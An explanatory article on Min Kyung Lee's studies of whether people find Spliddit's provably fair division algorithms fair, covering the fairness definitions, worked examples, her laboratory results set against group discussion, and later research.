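# Min Kyung Lee's studies of fair-division algorithms and group discussion

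## How does a fair-division algorithm decide who gets what?

Min Kyung Lee, a researcher in human-computer interaction, has studied whether people think an algorithm's division is fair when it is provably fair, a question that the mathematics of fair division leaves open. She did this work at Carnegie Mellon University and later at the University of Texas at Austin. The first of her two main studies, *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017), reported how people rated an algorithm's divisions and compared them with divisions that groups reached through discussion. The second, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), tested whether explaining the result, or letting the group change it, made it seem fairer.

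A fair-division algorithm takes each person's stated preferences and divides goods, tasks, rent or credit so that the result has a stated fairness property. Fair division became a mathematical subject during the Second World War with the work of Hugo Steinhaus, and economists and computer scientists have since studied it too. "Provably fair" means only that someone has chosen a fairness property, written it as a formula, and proved that the algorithm's output always satisfies it. Lee took up the empirical question of whether the formula matches what people mean by fair.

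### Spliddit

Both studies used algorithms from Spliddit, a free public website that Ariel Procaccia, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, launched in November 2014 with his student Jonathan Goldman. Goldman and Procaccia (2014), in *Spliddit*, describe three services, for dividing rent, goods and credit. Spice (2015), in *Carnegie Mellon Project Divides Everyday Tasks, Expenses*, reported that the site added services for chores and taxi fares in April 2015. By 2017 the site had attracted more than 100,000 users and solved more than 35,000 problems, according to Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*.

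One member of the group lists the people and what needs to be divided. Each person then enters their preferences without seeing anyone else's. For goods, they distribute 1,000 points across the items according to how much they value each one. Once everyone has finished, the algorithm computes a division, and everyone sees the result for the whole group. People don't bargain during this process, and they can't enter reasons for their numbers.

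The goods algorithm calculates what a set of items is worth to someone by adding up the points they gave each item. If they give chips 200 points and soda 100, the pair counts as 300, even if they want the soda only with the chips. Goldman and Procaccia accept this simplification because the fairness guarantees depend on it and it keeps the form short.

Spliddit launched in 2014 and went offline in 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024), which counts more than 30,000 rent problems on the site, the most of any service. Procaccia reports on his website that Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian have since got it working again, with a "vastly improved" algorithm for chores, and *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) uses data that the site held on June 13, 2025. The current chores algorithm is therefore not the one Lee's participants used.

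### The formal standards

In the definitions below, v_i(S) is the total number of points that person i gave to the items in a set S, and A_i is the share that person i receives. That person's points total is v_i(A_i), which Lee's papers call utility. The definitions follow *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019).

A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own:

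v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for all i and j.

Both sides of the formula use person i's own points. The definition doesn't compare one person's points total with another's, so a division can be envy-free even if one person is far more satisfied than another.

Envy-freeness up to one good is weaker. For every i and j with a nonempty share A_j, there must be some item g in A_j such that

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j without g).

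Person i may envy person j, but the envy would vanish if one item disappeared from j's share. (Nobody actually takes the item away. It is a way of measuring how large the envy is.)

The maximin share extends the old method of "I cut, you choose" to n people. Suppose person i sorts all the items into n bundles, knowing that everyone else will pick first. The cautious plan is to make the worst bundle as good as possible, and the value of that worst bundle is i's maximin share:

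MMS_i = the maximum, over all ways of making n bundles, of the smallest v_i(bundle).

A division A is efficient if no other division B has v_i(B_i) ≥ v_i(A_i) for every person i, with strict inequality for at least one. Efficiency by itself has little to do with fairness. For example, giving every item to one person who wants them all is efficient, since any other division would leave that person worse off.

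### Goods

Since May 24, 2016, Spliddit has divided goods by a rule that is short to state: of all possible divisions, take the one with the largest product of points totals,

v_1(A_1) × v_2(A_2) × … × v_n(A_n).

Economists use the term maximum Nash welfare for the division that maximizes the product of everyone's points totals. Totals of 900 and 100 have the same sum as totals of 500 and 500, but the product is much larger when both people get 500. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing they value.

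Suppose Ann and Ben have a chocolate bar, a bag of chips and a can of soda to divide. Ann gives them 700, 200 and 100 points; Ben gives them 400, 350 and 250. There are eight possible divisions. In two of them one person takes everything and the product is zero, which leaves these six:

| Ann receives | Ben receives | Ann's points total | Ben's points total | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
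| chocolate | chips, soda | 700 | 600 | 420,000 |
| chocolate, soda | chips | 800 | 350 | 280,000 |
| chocolate, chips | soda | 900 | 250 | 225,000 |
| chips | chocolate, soda | 200 | 650 | 130,000 |
| chips, soda | chocolate | 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
| soda | chocolate, chips | 100 | 750 | 75,000 |

The algorithm gives Ann the chocolate and Ben the rest. Ann values Ben's share at only 300 and Ben values Ann's at only 400, so neither envies the other. Both get more than their maximin shares, which are 300 for Ann and 400 for Ben. The division is also efficient. But Ann gets one item and Ben gets two, and she values her share at 700 points while he values his at 600. Someone who thinks fairness means an equal number of items, or equal satisfaction, could object to this division on grounds that none of the four formulas measures.

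It is easy to see why the product rule always gives an efficient division, at least when everyone can get something they value: if some other division raised one person's points total without lowering anyone else's, its product would be larger and the algorithm would have picked it. Envy-freeness up to one good takes a little more work. Suppose i envies j. Among the items in j's share that i values, take the item g for which j would lose the fewest points per point that i gained. The division already has the largest product, so moving g from j to i cannot increase it:

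[v_j(A_j) − v_j(g)] × [v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)] ≤ v_j(A_j) × v_i(A_i).

Because g has the lowest ratio of j's loss to i's gain of any item in j's share, its ratio is no higher than the ratio for the share as a whole. Combining the two facts and rearranging gives v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) ≥ v_i(A_j), so i's envy is at most the value i places on g.

Lee's first snack groups, which met in November and December 2015, used an older rule than this one. For three or more people, the older algorithm tried three standards in descending order: envy-freeness, then proportionality (everyone gets at least 1,000/n of their own points), then the maximin share. It used the highest standard the items allowed and chose the division with the largest combined points total among those that met it. Pairs got a separate method called Adjusted Winner, which equalizes the two people's points totals and nearly always has to split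 an item to do so. Under that method, Ann would have had to give Ben one-eleventh of the chocolate bar, leaving each of them with about 636 points.

A user's complaint led to the change. In January 2016, one of four brothers dividing an inheritance tried the demonstration version with three people and five items, with each person placing 200 points on every item. The algorithm gave three items to one person and one each to the other two, and he wrote in to ask why. Caragiannis and colleagues explain the result. Five items cannot be divided evenly among three people, so no division could be envy-free or proportional. Each person's maximin share was 200 points, because any way of making three bundles out of five items leaves at least one bundle with a single item or none. A split of three, one and one met that standard, and the points added up to 1,000 however the items were divided, so the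 old algorithm did not favor a more even split. The product rule favors two, two and one, which gives 400 × 400 × 200 = 32 million, against 24 million for three, one and one.

### Rent, chores and credit

Rent is the easiest case, because money can make up for a worse room. Each person divides the total rent among the rooms according to what each room is worth to them. A person's surplus is the value they put on their room minus the price they pay for it, and a division is envy-free if nobody would have a larger surplus in another room at that room's price. Such a division always exists, but there are usually many, and some look absurd. Gal, Mash and colleagues, in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (2016), give the example of three housemates with a total rent of $3, each of whom values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Charging the first housemate the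 full $3 and letting the others live for free is envy-free, because the first housemate's surplus is zero and would also be zero in either of the free rooms. Since April 2015 Spliddit has therefore picked, among the envy-free solutions, the one that raises the worst-off person's surplus as high as possible, which in this example means charging each housemate $1. When Gal and colleagues showed Spliddit users two envy-free solutions to their own rent problems, the users rated this kind of solution significantly fairer than an arbitrary alternative.

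For chores, each person states trade-offs, such as being willing to wash the dishes three times to avoid mowing the lawn once. The algorithm aims for an efficient division in which everyone sees their own workload as equally heavy. Lee and Baykal describe this equality as guaranteed, but the algorithm ensures it only on average. Most chores have to be assigned whole to one person, and Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores*, found that fewer than 20% of 2,613 real Spliddit problems allowed an exactly equal division. Spliddit's algorithm therefore used a lottery. It set the probabilities of different divisions so that the workloads were equal on average, then drew one. Procaccia said when the service opened that any leftover inequalities tend to balance out if the group repeats the process every week. Lee's participants divided their chores only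 once, so later draws could not even out any inequality.

In the credit service, each person says how the credit for a joint project should be split among the other members. Nobody's report affects their own share, and if all the reports agree, the result is the division they agree on. The service requires at least four people because, with three, no rule can have both properties and always hand out exactly 100% of the credit.

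### A correction to the guarantees

No algorithm can guarantee an envy-free division of indivisible goods, although Lee and Baykal, and Lee and colleagues, both write that Spliddit's goods service does so for three or more people. If two people want the same diamond, whoever goes without it will envy the other, and a third person who wants it would add to the envy. Goldman and Procaccia acknowledge this in their own description of the site. The older rule found an envy-free division whenever one existed, but the product rule guarantees envy-freeness only up to one good and can pass over a division that is fully envy-free. Suppose one person gives three items 500, 490 and 10 points, and another gives them 500, 100 and 400. If the first person gets the first item and the second person gets the other two, each has 500 points and neither envies the other. But the product rule gives the first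 person only the second item, because 490 × 900 is larger than 500 × 500, and that person then envies the other, whose share they value at 510.

The two papers also disagree about how much of the maximin share the algorithm guarantees. Lee and Baykal say two-thirds, which is correct for the rule in force in 2015, while Lee and colleagues say three-quarters. Their study built on the results of the 2017 paper, so its groups almost certainly used the product rule, which guarantees each of n people 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of their maximin share. That is one-half for three people and one-third for seven, the largest group size in the 2019 study. The three-quarters figure may come from tests on real problems, which are good evidence about typical cases but don't establish a guarantee. Across 1,281 real Spliddit problems, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the product rule always gave each person at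 least three-quarters of their maximin share, and in more than 95% of the problems everyone got their full share.

The practical difference is largest in small divisions like Lee's. The 2019 groups had 1.5 to 2 times as many food items as people, so many shares would have held only one or two items. If the share you envy consists of a single item, it can't violate envy-freeness up to one good, however badly you wanted that item. A participant who envied a neighbor's snacks may therefore have understood the result correctly.

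## Did people find the algorithm's divisions as fair as those they talked out?

On the whole, people found the algorithm's divisions less fair than those they talked out. In the second of two laboratory studies in their 2017 paper, Lee and Baykal had some groups divide chores by discussion and others with Spliddit. People in the discussion groups rated their divisions more than a point higher on a seven-point scale. In the first study, every group used Spliddit.

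### Ratings of Spliddit on its own

In November and December 2015, Lee and Baykal brought small groups into a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and had each group divide one thing with Spliddit. They dropped three sessions because of website glitches, absent participants or input errors, which left 55 people in 20 sessions. Twenty-four people divided snacks, 12 divided the rent of an apartment they imagined sharing, 11 divided the weekly chores of an imaginary household, and 8 divided the credit for a guessing game, with a $10 prize split according to that credit.

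After seeing the result, each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that their own assignment was fair and that the overall result was fair for the group. The mean was 5.04 for their own assignment and 4.95 for the group's result. Thirty percent of people rated their own assignment 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result that low. Lee and Baykal summarize this as about one third of participants seeing the algorithm's decisions as "less than fair".

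But 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so people who chose it neither agreed nor disagreed that the result was fair. Lee and Baykal don't say how many people chose exactly 4. Some people must have rated their own result lower, because the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.7. If all the ratings had been between 4 and 7, with a mean of 5.04, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 1.4. Still, the proportion who thought their share was unfair could be well under a third.

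These ratings also can't be compared with ratings of divisions people talked out, because no group settled its division by discussion alone. In half the sessions people talked briefly about their preferences before entering them, but Lee and Baykal don't give separate ratings for those groups. People might be just as lukewarm about divisions they reach by themselves.

### The kitchen experiment

Lee's comparison of the algorithm with group discussion ran in March and April 2016, with 103 people in 33 sessions. Sixteen groups (50 people) entered their preferences into Spliddit without consulting one another, while the other seventeen (53 people) had up to ten minutes to discuss the division. Everyone imagined they shared a house and had come home from a vacation to find the kitchen a mess just before a party.

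Each group divided real chores: washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor, sorting trash, making tea and coffee twice, and sorting 80 academic papers scattered on a table. Groups of four or five also squeezed lemonade, sorted candy into jars and filled ice cube trays. Lee and Baykal chose chores that people in a pilot survey had consistently ranked high or low, so that some would be clearly more attractive than others. Participants rated the division before and after doing their share of the work.

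| Mean fairness rating | Discussion | Spliddit | Test of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own result | 6 | 4.76 | F = 18.6, p < .001 |
| Group's result | 6 | 4 (probably 4.31) | F = 29.6, p < .0001 |

The F statistic grows as the gap between two means grows relative to chance variation. Members of a group share one division and influence each other's opinions, so Lee and Baykal used a statistical model that accounts for group membership. The sample is effectively 33 groups rather than 103 independent people, and the gap is still far too large to attribute to chance.

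One of the printed numbers has to be a mistake. The paper gives the Spliddit groups' mean for the group result as 4 with a standard error of 4.31. On a scale from 1 to 7 even the standard deviation can't be much above 3, and the standard error of a mean is smaller than that. Most likely 4.31 is the mean and ended up in the wrong place. The F value fits this reading. For two means, F is roughly the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors. If both standard errors were about 0.22, the value printed for the discussion groups, then

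(6 − 4.31)² / (0.22² + 0.22²) ≈ 29.5,

which is almost exactly the printed 29.6. A mean of 4 would give about 41. The gap for the group's result was therefore probably 1.7 points rather than 2. With either figure, the average Spliddit user was close to neutral about the group's division.

The ratings did not change after people had done the chores, so the gap was more than a first reaction to a list of tasks. (The whole session took little more than an hour, though, and some people may simply have repeated their earlier answers.)

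Later papers have merged this result with the "one third" figure. *Hide, Not Seek* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2023) says that in a third of cases participants judged Spliddit's division less fair than one reached by talking. That fraction comes from the 2015 sessions, which had no discussion-only groups. In the kitchen experiment each person used only one method, so nobody could compare the fairness of the two. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) omits the fraction but describes the comparison as covering rent, tasks and goods, when it covered only chores.

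### Interpersonal power and programming knowledge

Lee and Baykal predicted that people with high interpersonal power, meaning those who tend to lead discussions and feel influential in groups, would find discussion fairer because they trust the process and feel they can steer it. They also expected people who knew more about programming to find the algorithm fairer because they would understand it better.

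The prediction about power held for ratings of the group's result (F = 3.91, p = .05). People with high interpersonal power rated discussion noticeably higher than the algorithm, while those with low power rated the two about equally. Power made no difference to how people rated their own share. Lee and Baykal think powerful members may have shaped the rules for the group, or volunteered for unpopular chores, without trying to get the best deal for themselves.

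The prediction about programming failed. If anything, people who knew more about programming found their own share from Spliddit less fair (F = 3.42, p = .07). Programming knowledge had no effect on ratings of the group's result. Lee and Baykal suggest that programmers expected to control the outcome through their inputs and were disappointed, or that they knew more about the limits of such systems, but they have no data to distinguish these explanations.

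The evidence for both effects is weak. The F value for power gives a p-value just above .05 before rounding, and the paper reports four tests of this kind (two traits, each with two ratings). Even if neither trait mattered, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of .05 or lower nearly one time in five. The evidence for the overall gap between discussion and Spliddit is much stronger.

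### What could have caused the gap

People who talk through a division can argue for what they want, learn what the others want, and agree to the result in front of everyone. Spliddit users typed in numbers on their own and read the result. Any one of these differences might explain the whole gap, and since Lee and Baykal changed them all together, their data can't show which one matters. Hosseini and colleagues (2023) suggest that studies in which people discuss or modify a division may also reflect the "Ikea effect", a tendency to value things more after helping to make them. If so, people would rate a talked-out division highly almost regardless of what was in it.

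The divisions themselves may have differed too. Lee and Baykal recorded what each Spliddit user entered and what every group decided, but they don't report whether the talked-out divisions were more equal or closer to what people wanted. The lottery in Spliddit's chores algorithm could produce a lopsided division, so some of the low ratings might have been accurate judgments of worse divisions. Lee and Baykal also don't say whether they assigned sessions to the two methods at random.

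The study's conditions favored discussion. Lee and Baykal recruited people through a university website and campus flyers and paid them $10. The participants were mostly strangers, with an average age of 24, in groups of at most five. The worst outcome anyone faced was having to mop a floor, and ten minutes was plenty of time to discuss that. It is much less clear that heirs dividing an estate, or housemates who already resent each other over the dishes, would also rate the result a 6. Lee and Baykal acknowledge most of these limits and call for longer field studies.

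### Algorithms against human decision-makers

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, cite the 2017 paper as evidence that people prefer human decisions to algorithmic ones. The paper is weak support for that claim, because the discussion groups in the kitchen experiment made their own decisions rather than receiving them from another person. Studies that compare an algorithm with a manager or an official are more useful for this question. The people affected usually have no say in either case, so these studies can show how much the algorithm alone puts people off.

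Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people associate algorithmic decisions in the workplace with less justice, fairness and trust than human ones. The size of the effect depended on the type of interaction and on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

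In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment, 1,598 Americans read about public decisions on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Each person saw one of four procedures in all three settings. On a seven-point scale, mean fairness was 4.64 when a machine decided alone and 4.89 when a human did. The highest rating was 5.20, for a human who saw the machine's prediction but always made a separate analysis before deciding. When the human usually followed the machine, the rating was 4.84. All four means were above the midpoint, and the gap between human and machine was only a quarter of a point, a fifth of the gap that Lee and Baykal found for people's own chores. The kitchen experiment didn't include a similar mixed procedure, such as having a group discuss Spliddit's proposal before accepting it.

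Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated procedures without knowing how any case turned out, and people can like a procedure better than its results. Researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition found that participants preferred to have an algorithm decide but then rated its decisions as less fair than a human's, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. Similarly, in the research that Hosseini and colleagues (2025) review, people who read descriptions of several fair-division procedures tended to choose the sophisticated ones, but in other experiments the resulting divisions seemed no fairer than those from simple methods such as taking turns.

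The type of decision also matters. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked 228 people online to each read about a worker affected by one of four decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm.

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning maintenance jobs in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling shifts in a coffee shop | 3.96 | 3.61 |
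| Selecting job applicants for interviews | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-center workers | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Lee classed job assignment and scheduling as tasks that need "mechanical" skills, and hiring and evaluation as tasks that need "human" skills such as intuition. She expected algorithms to seem fairer at the human tasks, where a manager's bias can have more influence, but found the reverse. For the mechanical tasks, the differences were not statistically significant, and she concluded that people saw algorithms and managers as equally fair. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because with fewer than 60 people per scenario, the manager's true advantage in the factory results could be as large as about 0.9 points.

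They are harder to square with an advantage of 1.24 points, which is what discussion had over Spliddit when people rated their own chores. Giving out chores looks a lot like giving out maintenance jobs. If people simply objected to having an algorithm hand them tasks, the factory scenario should have shown a gap of about that size. (Lee's readers were judging on behalf of a fictional worker, though, and may have cared less than people about to do the work themselves.)

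Workers in one warehouse thought an algorithm assigned work more fairly than a person did. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022) describes a 15-day experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba, and Olin Blog (2021) reports that 50 workers took part. Half received their lists of products to pick from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and half from a human distributor, but the same rule determined the lists in both groups. The machine group rated its assignments as fairer by about one standard deviation and picked products 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. The main results held up in a second experiment with different warehouse workers, and Americans in online experiments also rated algorithmic task assignment as fairer. Bai, one of the researchers, attributes the higher productivity to the workers' belief that the algorithm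 is fair, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. But the workers' alternative was a person who might play favorites, so those who trusted the machine more could still prefer to sort out the work with colleagues.

The closest match to Spliddit is a field experiment by Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026). In 39 courses at a German university, students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics, and the same algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Some lecturers told their students that an AI had decided. Others said they would decide themselves, and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. Among the 329 students in the final sample, the supposed decision-maker made no detectable difference to perceived fairness. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as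 if there was one. Students who thought their own topic was more favorable tended to give higher fairness ratings. They rated favorability after the allocation, so this is a correlation, and feeling fairly treated may also have made them like their topic more.

None of these later studies repeats the comparison with group discussion. But in the warehouse and the classroom, people received real assignments from what they believed was an algorithm, and they rated it at least as fair as a human who assigned work by the same rule. The kitchen groups therefore probably did not mark Spliddit down just for being an algorithm. The gap more likely came from what people gained by talking, or from chore divisions that were actually worse.

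## Why did people call a mathematically fair division unfair?

Many people meant something by "fair" that Spliddit's definitions leave out. Under those definitions, whether a division is fair depends only on the numbers people typed in. In interviews for both studies in the 2017 paper, people also talked about equal amounts, other people's needs, and whether everyone had agreed to the result.

After the 2015 sessions, Lee and Baykal interviewed each participant separately for 10 to 15 minutes, and three researchers sorted the transcripts into themes. The counts below show how many people raised each theme, and Lee and Baykal warn against treating them as exact weights. They don't report whether the people who raised a complaint gave lower ratings, so the interviews suggest reasons for the ratings but don't prove them.

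### Equal amounts

About 65% of the 2015 participants thought an even split was essential to fairness, meaning that everyone should get the same quantity of something or the same monetary value. Many held to this even when the result matched their own or other people's preferences. One participant, asked whether they were satisfied, said "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair." About 35% judged their own result by how closely it matched what they had entered. (The paper says the 65% came from 25 sessions, but the analysis covered only 20. The likeliest count is 36 of the 55 people.)

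Lee and Baykal explain the disagreement with a distinction from Aristotle. Numerical equality gives everyone the same, while proportional equality accounts for differences between people. Spliddit's algorithms are based on proportional equality, but many participants expected numerical equality.

Nine of the 55 participants gave both ideas equal weight and let one make up for the other. One of them thought it was fair that a group member had to do the dusting, which she disliked, because her only other chore was cooking twice a week. The chores algorithm makes the same kind of trade by counting a disliked chore as a heavier load, so whoever gets it does less of the rest. That participant knew what the other person disliked, but when an uneven split depends on somebody else's private numbers, the rest of the group can't tell whether there was a good reason for it.

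### Needs and reasons

Some participants were willing to take a worse share to help someone else. They wanted to respect older people, make allowances for those with less money, or give way to anyone who felt strongly. One said he would want to know why people wanted particular options before deciding how far to compromise, but Spliddit has no field for reasons. Seven of the 55 participants said a discussion would have allowed more compromise.

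The formal definitions leave this out as well, because the value v_i(A_i) depends only on what person i receives. It doesn't reflect that i would be happier if a friend got the chocolate. The only way to be generous is to pretend not to want it, and with goods this can backfire. Because the points must add up to 1,000, someone who takes 300 points off the chocolate has to put them on other items, which a third person may want. Some participants adjusted their numbers to help others, but this didn't always have the intended effect.

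### Strength of feeling

Everyone has the same 1,000 points, so a person who badly wants the chocolate and a person who slightly prefers it can enter identical numbers. Lee and Baykal object that this treats everyone as caring equally. Some of their participants had no strong preferences, or would have lowered their own total for someone with a good reason.

Letting people choose their own totals wouldn't solve the problem under the product rule that Spliddit adopted in 2016. If Ann, in the earlier snack example, divided all her points by ten, the product for every possible division would also fall to a tenth, and the same division would still have the largest product. Envy-freeness wouldn't change either, because both sides of its formula use the same person's points. (A lower total could have mattered under the older rule for three or more people, which took combined points totals into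 account.)

It makes sense for the algorithm to ignore how strongly people feel, because if larger numbers earned larger shares, everyone would have an incentive to enter larger numbers. In a conversation, people can ask why someone cares so much and decide whether they believe the answer.

### Turning wishes into numbers

Even participants who accepted Spliddit's idea of fairness had to express their wishes as numbers, and all of them used rules of thumb to do it. Some ranked the options and then assigned proportional values. Others started from an even split and adjusted it.

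The chores form made this harder. Spliddit chose one chore at random as a baseline, and people stated their trade-offs by choosing between it and each of the other chores. People's estimates tend to stay close to whatever they start from, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A strong feeling about the baseline also affects every comparison. One participant disliked dishwashing so much that they almost never selected it. Another thought the calculation was fair but the process might not be, because every comparison involved dishwashing.

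Some people also used extreme multipliers to express strong preferences. For example, someone might say they would rather cook ten times than dust once, where another person would say twice. Lee and Baykal report that these numbers skewed the division for the whole group.

Suppose Cara and Dan have to cook seven times and dust once. Cara thinks dusting is as bad as cooking twice, and Dan thinks it is as bad as cooking once. Freeman and colleagues describe the rule: Spliddit sets each person's burden for the complete list of chores at 100, whatever multipliers they enter, and then makes the burdens equal and as small as possible. For Cara the complete list is worth nine cookings, and for Dan it is worth eight. Dan minds dusting less, so he does it. If Cara cooks x times, Dan cooks 7 − x times and dusts, and their burdens are equal when

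x/9 = (8 − x)/8, so x = 72/17 ≈ 4.24.

Each of them carries about 47% of their own total. Now suppose Cara claims that dusting is as bad as cooking ten times. Her total rises to 17 cookings, and the equation becomes

x/17 = (8 − x)/8, so x = 136/25 = 5.44.

Her exaggeration costs her more than one extra cooking. She was never going to get the dusting, and by inflating it she made each cooking look like a seventeenth of her burden instead of a ninth. By her true preferences she now carries 60% of the total, while Dan carries 32%. (Both results are averages over Spliddit's lottery. In any single draw, Cara cooks a whole number of times.)

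Cara would have gained from the opposite lie. If she had said that dusting was only 1.1 times as bad as cooking, she would have cooked 4.02 times. But if she had said 0.9, which is below Dan's figure, she would have had to dust and also cook about three times, which is worse for her than telling the truth. To lie successfully, she would need to know both the rule and Dan's answer.

Lee's participants knew neither, but some still entered numbers strategically to get what they most wanted, to help someone else, or to avoid competing for the same thing. The results sometimes surprised them.

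### What discussion supplied

In the 2016 kitchen experiment, the groups that talked could handle most of these problems as they came up. Lee and Baykal interviewed the 53 people in those groups, who described several things that Spliddit had no equivalent for.

In a group discussion, people could volunteer for chores and others could see them do it, while Spliddit users saw only the result. Three participants said their own chores were fair because they had chosen or agreed to them. One of them admitted to getting "the short end of the stick" but didn't blame anyone. Fourteen people, across 13 of the 17 groups, assumed that the others were content with their chores because they had accepted them.

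People could also compromise once they knew what the others wanted. Fourteen participants in 12 groups said they had done so. One took on the dishes because nobody was likely to volunteer for them and there weren't many.

Each group also made its own rules. In seven groups, some members volunteered first and the others divided what was left. Nine groups split the big jobs, such as sorting the papers, among several people. One group had everyone take one long chore and one short one. Twelve groups considered who was good at what. For example, a participant who had worked in kitchens took the lemonade because he could juice lemons quickly. Most of these rules were meant to equalize time or effort, which is close to what most of the 2015 participants had wanted from Spliddit.

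Lee and Baykal conclude that taking part made people responsible for the outcome and let each group decide what fairness meant. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on what people said after a pleasant exercise, about a result they had just agreed to. Anyone who had volunteered for a chore in front of four strangers had some reason to call the division fair.

Discussion could also favor more assertive people. One participant took the lead early by pointing out that the chores would all take about the same time, and said that this gave her credibility and let her choose what she wanted. Another stayed quiet, watched the others choose, and ended up washing the dishes. Lee and Baykal say that less assertive people were generally comfortable with this. Still, a person's acceptance of a division is weaker evidence that it was fair if that person didn't speak up.

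Some of the 2015 participants preferred Spliddit for related reasons. Nine of the 55 thought it was fairer because it was objective and treated everyone the same. Fourteen, each from a different session, valued it as a go-between in situations that could be awkward or tense, twice as many as said that discussion would have allowed more compromise. One of the fourteen said that nobody would want to tell another person they had done less work, so the computer's answer might be more accurate.

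### Evidence from other experiments

Lee and Baykal's interviews suggest that people compare shares across the group in ways that envy-freeness doesn't measure. The economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had already found this in bargaining experiments. According to Hosseini and colleagues' summary of their work, the bargainers cared more about avoiding inequality and about efficiency than about envy-freeness. In one experiment, pairs negotiated over four items that they could redeem for money, and each person knew what every combination was worth to both of them. They tended to start from the most equal division and look for one that was better for someone and worse for nobody, but they accepted it only if the gap between them stayed small. About half preferred 45 each to a split of 46 and 75, which would have given both people more.

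These experiments may understate how much envy matters in ordinary life. Gal and colleagues point out that goods with assigned values are only stand-ins for money, a limitation that Herreiner and Puppe acknowledged. You might envy your sister for getting your grandmother's ring, but you are unlikely to envy her for getting a token worth 46 units.

Gal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Spliddit users about their own rent. They invited 344 people and 46 took part. Each saw two envy-free solutions with the same room assignments but possibly different prices. One was arbitrary, and the other gave the worst-off person the largest possible surplus. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average happiness with their own room and price was 3.19 under the arbitrary solution and 4.27 under the other. Their fairness rating for everyone else's allocation was 2.82 under the arbitrary solution and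 4.15 under the other. In one case the arbitrary solution gave a tenant a surplus of $21 and his housemates $186 and $825, while the alternative gave all three $344. The tenant complained that under the arbitrary solution he seemed to be overpaying and the others got much more benefit.

Nobody in that example envied anyone else's room at its price, so the division was envy-free despite his complaint. He objected that people benefited unequally by their own valuations, whereas most of Lee's participants wanted equal amounts. Spliddit had used the better solution since April 2015, so a careless choice among envy-free solutions can't explain complaints from Lee's rent groups later that year.

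In their own 2025 study, Hosseini and colleagues found more support for the formal definitions. They asked 150 people online to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure, with a stated value for each piece. Some were asked whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. Across both questions, people judged envy-free divisions fair more often than any other kind. But only the swap question showed a clear advantage over divisions that gave everyone at least a quarter of the total value by their own valuations. That question is close to a direct test of envy, so the result partly follows from the choice of question.

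Two of their findings count against parts of Lee's explanation. Lee and Baykal thought people judged the group's result less fair because they couldn't see how satisfied the others were. In the pirate study, people were more likely to find their share acceptable when they didn't know how much the other pirates valued the treasure. These results may be compatible, because the kitchen groups learned about each other's preferences while they could still act on them, whereas the pirates learned about them only after someone else had divided the treasure.

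The other finding is that people were rarely altruistic. People who saw the other pirates' valuations swapped shares in 134 of 187 cases where they could gain at another pirate's expense, but in only 7 of 41 where they could help another pirate at their own expense. People who didn't see those valuations gave up a more valuable share for a less valuable one in just 8 of 289 cases. This makes it harder to believe that generosity is a large part of why people found Spliddit unfair. It is weak evidence about housemates, though, because the treasure was hypothetical, everyone received $1 whatever they chose, and the other pirates were fictional, with no needs that might prompt generosity, such as a bad back or trouble paying rent.

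Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave the same pirate scenarios to language models and compared their answers with those of the 150 people. In the main comparison, the models matched individual human answers between 55% and 67% of the time, and larger or more advanced models did no better. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off. All of them took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took less than half. In this respect, the models were closer than the people to the self-interested user that Spliddit's algorithms assume. Han and colleagues overstate the human share of selfless swaps when they call it "substantial", since people made only seven.

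### The theorists' reply

Spliddit's guarantees apply to the preferences people enter. When Cara exaggerates, the algorithm still equalizes the burdens she and Dan reported, and the proof remains correct. A theorist can reasonably say that an unfair result caused by false or incomplete preferences isn't a flaw in the mathematics.

Theorists also have reasons to expect honest entries. Gal and colleagues accept that no envy-free method for dividing rent can make honesty the best strategy in every case, but they doubt that strategic behavior matters much in practice. Spliddit users enter their values without seeing anyone else's, and most don't know how the algorithm works. Shah, who helped run the site, argues that the guarantee of an envy-free result encourages honesty, because people who don't know the others' preferences have a reason to tell the truth if they want to be sure of getting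 that result.

Lee's interviews show that some people answered dishonestly even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. Lee and Baykal argue more broadly that the interface is part of the system. It collects the numbers and presents the result, so a confusing form can undo the benefits of a sound algorithm. This argument is strong for anchoring and extreme multipliers, since a guarantee about people's true preferences is of little use if the form can't collect them.

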